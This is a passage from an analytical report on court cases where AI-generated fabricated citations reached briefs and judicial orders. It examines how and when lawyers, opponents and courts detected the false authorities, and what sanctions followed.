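so the reader has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. But on average the reader will find only 5 × 9 ÷ 27, or 1.7, of the nine. If the reader checks only whether the cases exist, the chance of finding either of the two nonexistent ones falls to about 34%. Wilner did not choose at random, but he opened "several" decisions and found two errors, which is close to what the calculation predicts.

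For the same reason, a filing and the citations in it can have different detection lags. Wilner found two errors within about four hours. The others, including "Davis", are first known to have been noticed when the lawyers reported them, up to four days after filing.

### A correction limited to what he had asked about

Wilner's email asked the lawyers to check two citations, and they replaced those two. The third version of the brief replaced the invented sentence with a genuine one from *National Steel*, but the page number was still wrong. It also replaced "Booth" with an Arizona ruling, but kept the sentence that the citation supported, which was about what "California courts" think. Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who had drafted the brief, wrote to Wilner that the two references had been "inadvertently included". He did not mention AI, and later swore that he had not known about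 it.

Vahedy had confirmed the replacements before sending that email, but nobody had checked the other citations. His senior colleague Ryan Keech later swore that by then he could see that any cite-check had gone wrong. But Keech was still confident that the problem was limited to the two citations Wilner had queried, and he blamed it on the formatting and upload problems that Ellis George had reported that day.

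Wilner was not satisfied with the explanation. He had also noticed that the second version, which an Ellis George assistant had described as having only "cosmetic" changes, contained a string of random letters in the middle of the false *National Steel* quotation. Copeland later attributed the letters to a typing error and an upload problem. The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to say whether they had used AI, and required Copeland or Keech to review every citation and quotation personally and report any problems Wilner had missed. The filing lawyers had skipped this check, and Wilner's email had not made them do it.

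Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each swore that he had made such a check. Their lists have the same ten entries in nearly the same words, and Copeland said that he had compared findings with his colleagues, so the three lists are not independent. They also share some mistakes, although the lawyers' statements were meant to correct the citations. All three give page 477 for the genuine *National Steel* sentence, although Wilner had already told them that he found it on page 483. All three also cite two real cases to show that "Booth" at least stated good law, but get both citations wrong. *Boone v. Vanliner* is in volume 91 of the Ohio reports, not volume 9, and *Zurich v. State Farm* is in A.D.2d, a New York series, not in A.2d, which covers other states. These look like typing errors.

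Wilner had told the lawyers to keep his order and their statements off the public docket until he resolved the matter. If he had accepted Vahedy's email, the public would probably never have learned that anyone had questioned the brief, and "Davis" would have stayed in it.

### The outline that each firm expected the other to check

Two firms represented Lacey because one of her lawyers had moved from Ellis George to K&L Gates during earlier litigation. Copeland, an Ellis George partner, was preparing for a trial set to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. To save time, he researched the outline with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and with Google Gemini. He could not say which tool had produced the errors, or whether he had introduced some of them while copying his notes. He did not tell K&L Gates that he had used AI, and nobody there asked where the citations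 came from.

Vahedy had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. According to his statement in C.D. Cal., he believed that the outline's citations were "already cite checked". He verified the cases that he had found himself on Westlaw, but not the riskier ones from the outline. Keech read the draft and made general comments. On 13 April Copeland approved the text and said that his firm would finalise and file it, and Keech presumed that this would include a cite-check.

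Copeland assumed that someone had already checked the citations. Ellis George later explained that Copeland had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide" and expected the people drafting the brief to check the authorities. So K&L Gates relied on Ellis George when it received the outline and again when it handed back the draft, while Ellis George relied on K&L Gates during the drafting. No single procedure covered both firms, whereas the lawyers who made the false assumptions in *Johnson v. Dunn* belonged to one practice group, whose leader could have set a procedure for all of them.

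K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using each AI tool until they had been trained on it, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The policy restricted what the firm's own lawyers could generate but did not cover text emailed by a trusted colleague outside the firm. A rule that someone must look up every citation, whatever its source, would have covered both.

Copeland also swore that his colleagues had added "the vast majority" of the authorities. But if all nine bad citations came from his outline, his colleagues supplied at most 18 of the 27, or two-thirds. Either he exaggerated, or some of the errors came from elsewhere. The firms said that some of the errors, such as wrong page numbers, were separate from the AI-generated material.

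A similar handover occurred in *United States v. Cohen*. The lawyer, who was not sanctioned, had attributed the three fictitious cases he cited to another lawyer, but they came from his client, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. According to Fortune (2023), E. Danya Perry, who also represented Cohen, discovered that the cases were false.

### What the firms paid

Wilner found conduct "tantamount to bad faith", which in the federal courts of the western states can include recklessness combined with an improper purpose. He relied on the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the citations and, "perhaps most egregiously", the defective third version. K&L Gates argued that it had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner attributed the resubmission to K&L Gates, while Keech swore that Copeland had filed it. The signature block on the third version names Copeland, but the email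 with it came from Vahedy.

Wilner ordered the two firms to reimburse State Farm for about $26,100 in special master's fees, the cost of dealing with the false citations. He also ordered them to pay $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees, which its lawyers had put at nearly $25,000. The firms were jointly liable for the total of $31,100. He did not sanction any of the lawyers individually, calling the episode a "collective debacle" and accepting their apologies as sincere.

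He also struck every version of the brief and refused Lacey the documents and private review she had sought. ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms* describes the refusal as barring further discovery on the issue. Lacey had done nothing wrong and owed none of the money, but she lost that part of her case. Her lawyers had argued that the brief's statements of law were correct even where its citations were false. Wilner agreed that the statements were not far off but called the argument a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

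## Noland v. Land of the Free: the appeal court found what the opponents had not reported

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the defendants' lawyer answered a brief in which nearly every quotation was false, and he apparently did not notice until the judges told him. By contrast, State Farm's lawyers in *Lacey* had the false brief for about four hours and did not have to write a reply.

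Sylvia Noland had worked as a leasing agent for the owners of an office building and an event space in Los Angeles. She sued them in 2018, mostly over unpaid wages and commissions. The trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no facts need to be decided at trial. Noland appealed on 25 July 2023 and lost on 12 September 2025. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the judges would not normally have published a ruling on such an ordinary dispute. They published it as a warning because no California court had yet addressed legal authority made up by AI.

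### Twenty-one false quotations out of 23

The judges found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in Noland's opening brief were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more fabricated quotations. Most of the cited cases were real, but many did not support the points her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, cited them for, and a few did not exist.

Some of the false quotations supported Noland's main argument. A trial judge had rejected the defendants' first motion for summary judgment because they gave too little notice, and they had then filed nearly the same motion again. Mostafavi argued that the law barred a second attempt. He quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as holding that the bar applied "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds", as had happened in Noland's case. The real *Schimmel* decision does not mention summary judgment.

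*Schimmel* is a real case, so Michael Yadegari, the defendants' lawyer, would have had to open it to discover the false quotation. The opposing lawyer in the foreclosure appeal that the New York State Bar Association describes had an easier task, because the cases at issue did not exist.

Yadegari may also have felt no need to read Mostafavi's cases. In *Le Francois v. Goel* (2005), the California Supreme Court held that trial judges may reconsider their earlier rulings of this kind, and the appeal judges treated that decision as settling the point. A lawyer with such a decision on his side can win without reading the other side's cases. The appeal court's opinion does not describe Yadegari's brief, so it is unknown whether he relied on *Le Francois*.

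Yadegari's silence about another citation is harder to explain. Mostafavi wanted the court to punish him personally for postponing the trial. Yadegari had sworn that an SUV ran him over while he was riding a scooter, and Mostafavi claimed this was false. The brief cited "Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co." as a case where a court had imposed sanctions for "similar baseless claims of personal hardship". The judges concluded that "Goldstine" appears to be fabricated. Yadegari had a strong reason to look up the case, but he may have thought the accusation too weak to research, since the trial judge had already rejected it.

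The opinion doesn't give dates for the briefs or the order to show cause, so the exact detection lag can be calculated only from the docket. Noland's notice of appeal came 780 days before the final ruling, and the briefs, the order, Mostafavi's written response and the oral argument all fell between the two. The lag was therefore shorter than 780 days, probably by many months.

The court itself detected the errors. The judges issued the order to show cause on their own initiative before oral argument. They wrote that Mostafavi would have discovered the errors "as we did" if he had read the cases, but did not say whether a judge or a member of staff noticed first.

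### Written by hand, rewritten by ChatGPT, checked by other AI tools

Mostafavi said at oral argument that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the enhanced versions through other AI platforms to look for errors. He admitted that he did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

The opinion names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as tools he relied on. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, writes that they "amplified each other's fabrications". Mixon is the managing attorney of the court that decided the appeal, but his description goes further than the opinion, which reproduces no output from any of the tools. The tools that checked ChatGPT's text may have added false quotations or only failed to catch the ones it had written. These checks, like Feldman's three AI reviews in *Flycatcher*, did not replace looking up the cases.

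Like the lawyer in *Mattox*, Mostafavi had ChatGPT rewrite his own draft. He could have found every quotation he had not added himself by comparing the rewritten brief with that draft, which requires no legal database. Instead, he left the final changes and checks to software.

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI tools invent legal sources. The judges accepted his statement but did not treat his ignorance as an excuse. The press had covered the problem since 2023, and the State Bar of California had warned lawyers in November 2023 to review and correct AI output.

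### A $10,000 sanction, but no fees for the opponents

Mostafavi asked to correct his briefs instead of paying a penalty. He described the errors as "isolated" and said his legal arguments were sound even where the citations were not. The judges rejected both claims. Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were false, and the judges did not think it was their job to find real cases for him.

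The judges ruled that the appeal was frivolous and that the briefs broke a court rule requiring authority for each point. They ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000. Another California court had noted in 2013 that sanctions for frivolous appeals generally ran from $6,000 to $12,500, based mainly on the court's cost of processing the appeal. The *Noland* judges thought those costs had risen, but chose what they called a conservative figure because Mostafavi had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional.

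The defendants had asked for all their legal fees for the appeal. The judges refused because the defendants had not reported the false citations and seemed to have learned of them from the order to show cause. The judges also noted that the defendants had filed no sworn statement of their fees. That omission alone might have defeated the request, so *Noland* supports a duty to check less strongly than commentators often imply.

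The reasoning about notice is partly sound, because a lawyer who did not know the quotations were false spent no time exposing them. But Yadegari spent time answering an appeal that the court found frivolous, and California law lets judges compensate a respondent for that time. The defendants recovered only their ordinary appeal costs.

The defendants' failure to notice the false authority may also have helped the appeal avoid dismissal. The judges wrote that the false authority would have justified striking the opening brief or dismissing the appeal. They decided the merits anyway because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done and because the defendants had responded on the merits. Barago treats this as another missed opportunity, though the defendants won.

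### Three more cases that opponents let through

The law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) asked within days whether the court's refusal to award fees was a sign that courts now expect lawyers to detect an opponent's false citations. A federal judge in Texas had already stated a similar expectation in July.

In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the plaintiff's lawyer, Edward Piña, filed a response to the City's motion to dismiss. He cited four cases with badly wrong dates, numbers and courts, and misstated what they had held. His only accurate citation was one the City had supplied in its motion. The court found the errors on its own review, according to Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo's order. Piña then discovered that a law clerk in his office had used AI, and the judge fined him $2,500.

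Garcia Marmolejo added that the City "could have flagged" the citations in a reply or a supplementary filing. She did not consider this oversight sanctionable, but wrote that she expects all parties to alert the court to such errors, because false citations may otherwise go unnoticed and lead to a result that the law does not support. She also described the Laredo court as one of the busiest in the country, with few resources to spare for finding false citations.

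The errors in the Seventh Circuit's *Dec v. Mullin* were fewer and mattered less. Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen, was appealing against the dismissal of her immigration suit. Her opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation in its section on the standard of review, which explains how closely an appeal court examines the ruling below. Nobody disputed that standard. The docket reproduced in Habeas Dockets' *Danuta Dec v. Kristi Noem* (2025) shows that her lawyer filed the brief on 24 September 2025 and that the government, after an extension, had until 24 November to respond. The government's lawyers did not report the errors, and the judges raised them at oral argument on 24 February 2026.

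Dec's lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible, partly because there were so few errors, and admonished her but imposed no other penalty. If she was right about the source, the same invented cases are in an older brief that nobody has identified. The judges also wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

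Both sides cited invented cases in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, so neither was in a position to complain about the other. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the City over unpaid legal fees. The City's lawyers cited one invented case in their motion for summary judgment, and Withers's lawyers cited two in opposing it. The City's lawyers cited three more in a separate motion challenging fees that the judge had already ordered them to pay.

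Judge Sharion Aycock's court discovered the problem when it reviewed the briefs and could not find some of the authorities. All four lawyers in the case first learned of the invented citations from her order to show cause of 10 December 2025. The exact day of the discovery is unknown. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* places the review in November, but the order gives a November date only for the City's first motion.

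Neither side caught the other's fabricated citations, and lawyers who did not look up their own side's cases were unlikely to look up the opponent's. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted with AI and did not verify the result, and a local lawyer who signed without checking the citations. Mark McClinton, the City's local lawyer, did not know that his colleague was filing the motions. He had let her put his signature on earlier papers that he had not read.

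The court also missed some errors. After the order, Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, reviewed every citation his side had filed in that court. She found a false quotation and other misstatements of law in further filings, and one of the invented cases also appeared in a second filing.

Aycock fined the two drafters, Kathleen Wilson and Kathryn Williams, $2,500 and $3,500 respectively, and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. By then Wilson had filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, two months after apologising to Aycock in person. Aycock punished the lawyers for their own filings and did not criticise either side in her order for missing the other's errors.

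The known dates give these upper limits for the detection lag:

| Case | First false filing | First dated sign that the court had noticed | Longest possible detection lag | Ruling on the false citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Elizondo* | 22 May 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 28 days | 23 July 2025 |
| *Withers* | 5 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 35 days | 8 June 2026 |
| *Dec* | 24 September 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 153 days | 30 March 2026 |
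| *Noland* | Not dated in the opinion | Before oral argument, not dated | Under 780 days | 12 September 2025 |

The true lag in *Dec* was probably shorter than 153 days, because the judges had the question ready before the hearing. The earliest filing considered in *Withers* is the City's motion, so any false citation that Ridgeway found in an earlier filing would have gone unnoticed for longer.

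### Whether an opponent has to check

The clearest statement of a duty to check an opponent's citations comes from a Minneapolis trial court. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) reports that in *Nuvola v. Wright*, the court held in November 2025 that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, and that this includes "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. The court found it "troubling" that one lawyer had not done this, but did not sanction him because he had cited no invented cases himself.

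Commentators disagree about how far *Dec* goes in the same direction. Berman (2026) writes in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* that the answer to whether lawyers must catch an opponent's false authorities "may be edging toward yes". National Law Review points out that the Seventh Circuit imposed no formal duty to audit an adversary's work. That reading is better, because the court's remark was one mild sentence and carried no penalty. But the remark is striking because the errors were in citations for a standard that the government accepted. The government had nothing to gain from looking up those cases, so the judges seem to have expected its lawyers to check for the court's benefit.

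April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University's law school, told ABA Journal that representing a client zealously includes carefully reading the cases an opponent relies on, and that a lawyer who does so should notice the ones that don't exist. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects to punishing lawyers for an opponent's errors. Rule 11 and the ethics rule against false statements to a court concern what lawyers themselves submit, so he sees a "slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate. But he accepts that a judge disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse relief, and that checking only the citations that look odd is no longer enough.

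The two are closer than they sound, since both expect a competent lawyer to check citations and Wilkinson objects to the penalty. The harder disagreement is over whether the lawyer owes that check to the client or to the court. If the lawyer owes it to the client, the client can decide that looking up routine citations isn't worth the money, but if it is owed to the court, the client has to pay for it anyway.

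Checking an opponent's quotations costs little per brief. If a lawyer takes three minutes to open a case and search for the quoted words, checking the 23 quotations in Noland's opening brief would take 69 minutes and cost about $660 at the $575 hourly rate that Failla approved in *Flycatcher*. But most briefs contain no fabrication. If one in 100 does, clients together spend about $66,000 for each bad brief their lawyers find, and the other 99 checks provide only reassurance. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Dec* that lawyers can now submit a whole brief to Westlaw or Lexis for a citation check, which should cost subscribers considerably less. The court was discussing lawyers' checks of their own briefs, but the same service would work on an opponent's.

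Judges recognise that the expense is unfair. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a federal judge in Texas quoted *Mata* in saying that the opposing party "wastes time and money in exposing the deception". According to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use*, he made the lawyer who had used a chatbot reimburse the other side for its reply brief.

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check an authority when it matters to their answer, because they should read it for their client's sake anyway. By that standard, Yadegari should have opened *Schimmel*, or at least looked for "Goldstine". The reason is much weaker for the citations in *Dec*. Whoever wrote or copied them could have checked them with the least work, and a general duty on opponents to check would make clients who had done nothing wrong pay for it.

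### Fees for opponents who reported errors

Some courts have made lawyers pay for the work of finding their fabricated citations. In *Williams v. Honl*, which Barago describes, the respondent in an Oregon appeal identified several AI-generated errors in the opening brief. In April 2026 the court awarded just over $8,000 for answering that brief and dealing with the order to show cause. The respondent had supported the request with a detailed billing statement, which the defendants in *Noland* had not done.

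In *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an employment case in Arizona, the Rule 11 motion worked as its drafters intended. The defendant pointed out invented citations in several of the plaintiff's papers, including the original complaint. The plaintiff's lawyers filed corrections that did not fix everything, and blamed a law clerk for filing the wrong version of a brief. The defendant then moved for sanctions. In March 2026 the judge ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay for the time spent identifying the fabricated citations and for the motion.

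Awards to opponents can be small. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* (2025) reports that lawyers in a Texas state court received $2,000 after filing their own motion for sanctions. Some awards are much larger, but it is not always clear that the recipients had reported the errors. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a Chicago case in which a judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500 towards the opponents' fees, but it does not identify who noticed the 14 misrepresentations of law in the firm's brief.

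A party that asks for fees after others have reported fabricated citations may be refused. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York that Barago also recounts, two defendants pointed out in a joint reply that some cited cases did not exist, and the judge issued an order to show cause. A third defendant, whose own reply had not mentioned the fabricated citations, then also asked for fees. The judge refused in April 2026, finding no evidence that its lawyer had spent any particular number of hours on them.

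## Shahid v. Esaam and Torres Campos v. Munoz: invented cases that reached a judge's order

The judges in *Noland* found the false quotations before they decided the appeal. But in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, and *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog, trial courts signed orders that relied on invented cases. The losing party in each case had to ask a higher court to undo the result. A party's lawyer appears to have written both orders.

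### Two invented cases in a Georgia divorce order

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He served his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means placing a public notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her.

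Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. After a hearing, the trial judge ruled for Esaam in an order that relied on two of them. Judge Jeffrey Watkins of the Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). He did not determine who put the two cases into the order, because his court cannot settle disputed facts. Most likely Lynch copied them from her response, though someone in the trial judge's chambers could have done so.

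Shahid pointed out both invented cases when she applied for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted permission in a short order, *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), dated 18 July 2024. Lynch's response cannot have come before October 2023, so the detection lag was under ten months. The trial court's order stood until the appeal judges vacated it on 30 June 2025, at least 347 days after Shahid had told them about the invented cases.

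In her appeal brief, Lynch ignored Shahid's point about the two cases and cited others instead. Of the brief's 15 citations, seven were to nonexistent cases and four to real cases that had nothing to do with the points they were cited for. One invented case, "Johnson v. Johnson", supported a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal. Georgia's appeal courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute Lynch relied on does not allow such an award. The judges suspected AI but had no information about how she wrote the brief. They imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most their rules allow, payable to Shahid.

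Esaam's one respectable argument was that Shahid had supplied no transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appellate judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to rebut that presumption. He sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether Esaam had served his wife properly.

Eugene Volokh covered the ruling within days on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). By then there had probably been hundreds of filings with invented citations, but this was the first time Volokh had seen a court note one in a judge's order.

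### A dog custody order drafted by the losing side

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz dissolved their domestic partnership in 2022. Two years later Torres asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. Readers can follow two invented cases, "Marriage of Twigg" and "Marriage of Teegarden", from one document to the next in Justice Martin Buchanan's appeal opinion, which the State Bar of California reprints in *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*.

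| Date | Document | Author | Invented cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Letter to Torres's lawyer | Bonar | Both |
| 2024 | Declaration filed with the court | Munoz, with Bonar as her lawyer | "Twigg" |
| After the hearing of 19 September 2024 | Proposed order, which the court signed | Torres's lawyer | Both |
| August 2025 or later | Opposition to Torres's first motion to reinstate his appeal | Bonar | Both |
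| Later | Second motion to reinstate | Torres's lawyer | Reports both as invented |
| Later | Opposition to the second motion | Bonar | Both, with new false details for "Twigg" |

The volume and page given for "Twigg" belong to a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. The real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns support payments to a sick husband.

"Twigg" may not have come from either lawyer's chatbot. Munoz swore that she found it in a Reddit article that a paralegal friend had sent her. The article, by a blogger and animal rescuer named Sassafras Patterdale, described "Twigg" as a "watershed" ruling. It is unknown where Patterdale got it. Buchanan thought "Teegarden" probably came from AI.

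How "Teegarden" reached the order is less clear. In the pre-hearing papers Buchanan quotes, it appears only in Bonar's letter, which she sent to Torres's lawyer, not to the court. Either someone cited it at the hearing, which has no transcript, or Torres's lawyer took it from the letter. The first explanation is more likely, because the court commissioner who heard the case approved the draft order as matching the oral ruling. Bonar said she could not remember whether anyone had argued either case.

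The commissioner ruled against Torres and then told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling, which is how she came to put two invented cases into an order against her own client. A lawyer writing up a ruling is trying to record what the court decided, and may feel that it is no longer her place to question the choice of authorities. Looking them up would still have helped Torres, because she could have told the commissioner that the cases supporting the ruling did not exist.

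### How the losing side finally noticed

In August 2025 the appeal court dismissed Torres's appeal because he had not filed an opening brief. He asked the judges to reinstate it and called the legal question novel. Bonar answered that "Twigg" and "Teegarden" had already settled it. The judges denied the motion, apparently without noticing that the cases did not exist. Torres then filed a second motion, which said for the first time that both were "invented case law".

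Bonar's answer to the first motion probably prompted the search, because Torres now had to deal with the two cases to argue that the question was new. It may also have helped that a different lawyer was reading the citations. Buchanan refers to the lawyer who drafted the order as "her", while the lawyer listed for Torres on appeal is David Beavans.

The opinion does not give the date of the second motion, but it cannot be earlier than August 2025. The court therefore learned of the invented cases at least 316 days after the hearing, and even longer after Munoz's declaration.

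Bonar called the accusation "baseless" and blamed Torres's lawyer for poor research. She supplied two more citations for "Twigg" and a date of decision, all false. She admitted that the case did not exist only after the judges reinstated the appeal and ordered her to produce a copy of it. She never fully explained the false citations and date, though she conceded at oral argument that they might have come from AI tools.

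### Why one order fell and the other stood

Buchanan agreed with Torres that the family court had made a legal error. Citing *Shahid*, he reasoned that a judge who relies on nonexistent cases has not exercised discretion according to law. But he held that Torres had forfeited the argument by not raising it in time. Torres's own lawyer had drafted the order without verifying the citations, and nobody on Torres's side had objected before the commissioner signed it.

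Torres also wanted the appeal court to adopt a list of factors for deciding who keeps a pet. He lost on that point because he had not supplied a transcript or an agreed summary of the hearing. Shahid had no transcript either, but her appeal court excused this because of the invented cases.

So on 5 March 2026 the appeal court affirmed the order, and Munoz kept the dog. Bonar had to pay $5,000 and report the sanction to the state bar. The same court had recently imposed $1,500 and $1,750 on other lawyers for citing fabricated cases, but Buchanan thought Bonar's conduct was much worse because she had defended "Twigg" with new fabrications. He said that Torres's trial lawyer had breached her duty to the court but did not fine her.

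The forfeiture rule sensibly stops a party from keeping quiet about an error in the trial court, waiting for the result, and then using the error to get a second hearing. Nothing suggests that Torres did this, since the error hurt him from the start. The judges could have excused the forfeiture, but they declined because that would also have excused his lawyer. The ruling therefore stood against Torres because his lawyer had skipped a check, and it benefited the party whose side had introduced the invented cases. Buchanan pointed out that the commissioner might have reached the same result using real law.

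### Everyone checks the draft for something else

Proposed orders are common in state trial courts, where judges hear many cases and have little help. The winning side usually copies the authorities from its own brief into the draft. The opponent may check whether the draft matches the ruling, and the judge does the same before signing, but a draft that matches can still cite a case that does not exist.

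None of the trial judges has publicly explained why they signed. The most likely reason is that judges assume citations are sound when neither side objects. That assumption is natural in an adversarial system, but a judge can't tell from silence whether the opponent checked the citations. Suppose that one proposed order in 20 contains a false citation, and that opponents check half of these orders and report every false citation in the ones they check. Silence then lowers the chance of a false citation from 5% to about 2.6%. If opponents check only one order in ten, silence lowers it only to about 4.5%.

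After the judge signs, lawyers can make the same mistake by trusting the citations in the order. Bonar told the appeal court that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were part of the trial court's record. This was a poor excuse for her, since she had sent "Twigg" to Torres's lawyer herself, but a lawyer new to the case might reasonably believe it. James Mixon, the court attorney who wrote about *Noland*, calls this "citation laundering" in *Citation Laundering* (2026), because a fake case gains legitimacy as it passes through real legal documents.

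On 12 September 2025, 74 days after the *Shahid* ruling, a trial judge in Clayton County, Georgia, signed an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. Deborah Leslie, a prosecutor, had largely written the order with AI and had not verified its citations. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, lists nine citations that either did not exist or did not support the point, and the justices later identified two more.

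This time the appeal court caught the false citations, when Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised them at oral argument on 18 March 2026, 187 days after the trial judge had signed the order. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026) reports that he waited until both lawyers had finished their arguments. Leslie denied that the false citations had been in her draft and said that someone had revised it. Peterson pointed out that the prosecution's earlier brief contained the same material, and nine days later Leslie admitted using AI for both.

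Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations. His client had a life sentence, and the order cited many authorities against her, so he had a very strong reason to check them. The justices suspended Leslie from practice before them for six months, vacated the order, and told the trial judge to issue a new one not drafted by either side's lawyers. This removes the risk of the judge signing a lawyer's false citations, but it causes delay. Fleischman complained in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) that his client would spend more time in prison because of the state's mistake.

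Appeal courts in both states now tell trial judges to check lawyers' citations. The Georgia justices "strongly encourage" careful review of proposed orders. In California, Buchanan's court recommended new rules on verification. Eight days after its ruling, it added a passage about a gap in the existing rules, which require judges and court staff who use AI to take reasonable steps to verify the output but appear not to cover a judge who signs a lawyer's AI-assisted draft. Requiring judges to verify those drafts would help only if someone in chambers had time to look up the cases. A simpler rule would make the drafting lawyer attach a copy of each decision from a legal database, which Lynch and Leslie could not have done for cases that did not exist.

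### Two federal orders that went wrong in chambers

Federal judges usually write their own opinions, with help from law clerks and interns. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders containing false material that their staff had introduced.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix on 30 June, the day the *Shahid* ruling came out. On 22 July the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman of the large firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, sent him a list of errors in the ruling. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later summarised them in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). Neals had attributed to the defendants words that they said they never used, credited quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases. The list includes no invented cases.

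Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In late August he filed a corrected version and again refused to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The defendants filed an unopposed motion asking him to clarify or correct the order, and he replaced it on 23 July. A later committee statement, *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, lists the errors in Wingate's and Neals's orders together. They include misquoted state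 law and references to people who did not appear in the case. Those two errors probably come from Wingate's order, because Grassley's letter to Neals mentions neither.

The five orders compare as follows:

| Order | Who drafted it | Who noticed | First dated notice | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winning side's lawyer | The losing party | By 18 July 2024; date of order not given | Vacated at least 347 days after notice |
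| *Torres Campos* | The losing side's lawyer | The losing party | At least 316 days after the hearing | Affirmed |
| *Payne* | The prosecutor | The state supreme court | 187 days after the order | Vacated after 235 days |
| *CorMedix* (Neals) | Chambers; an intern did research with AI | The losing party | 22 days after the order | Withdrawn after 23 days |
| Mississippi schools case (Wingate) | A law clerk, with AI | The losing party | At most 3 days after the order | Replaced after 3 days |

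The defendants in the two federal cases noticed much sooner. They had just lost and were reading the order for the first time, whereas Torres's lawyer was reading her own draft. CorMedix's side could also recognise quotations that its own people never gave, which no database can do. Both sets of defendants could go straight back to the judge, who could correct the order within a day or so.

### The cite-check that two chambers skipped

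Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 to ask whether they or their staff had used AI. They answered through Robert Conrad, director of the federal courts' administrative office. Their letters are the most direct account available of how review by clerks and interns can fail, a subject that confidentiality normally keeps out of court opinions.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers prohibited this, but he had given the rule only verbally. The intern's law school also had a strict policy against it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket.

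Both judges said that a draft normally goes through several levels of review, including a commercial cite-checking tool whose results the clerks verify. Both said the published text had missed this review because it was an early draft that staff had docketed by mistake. Their wording was nearly identical, and each called it a draft "that should have never been docketed". The two letters may reflect shared advice, so they are weaker evidence than two independent explanations would be.

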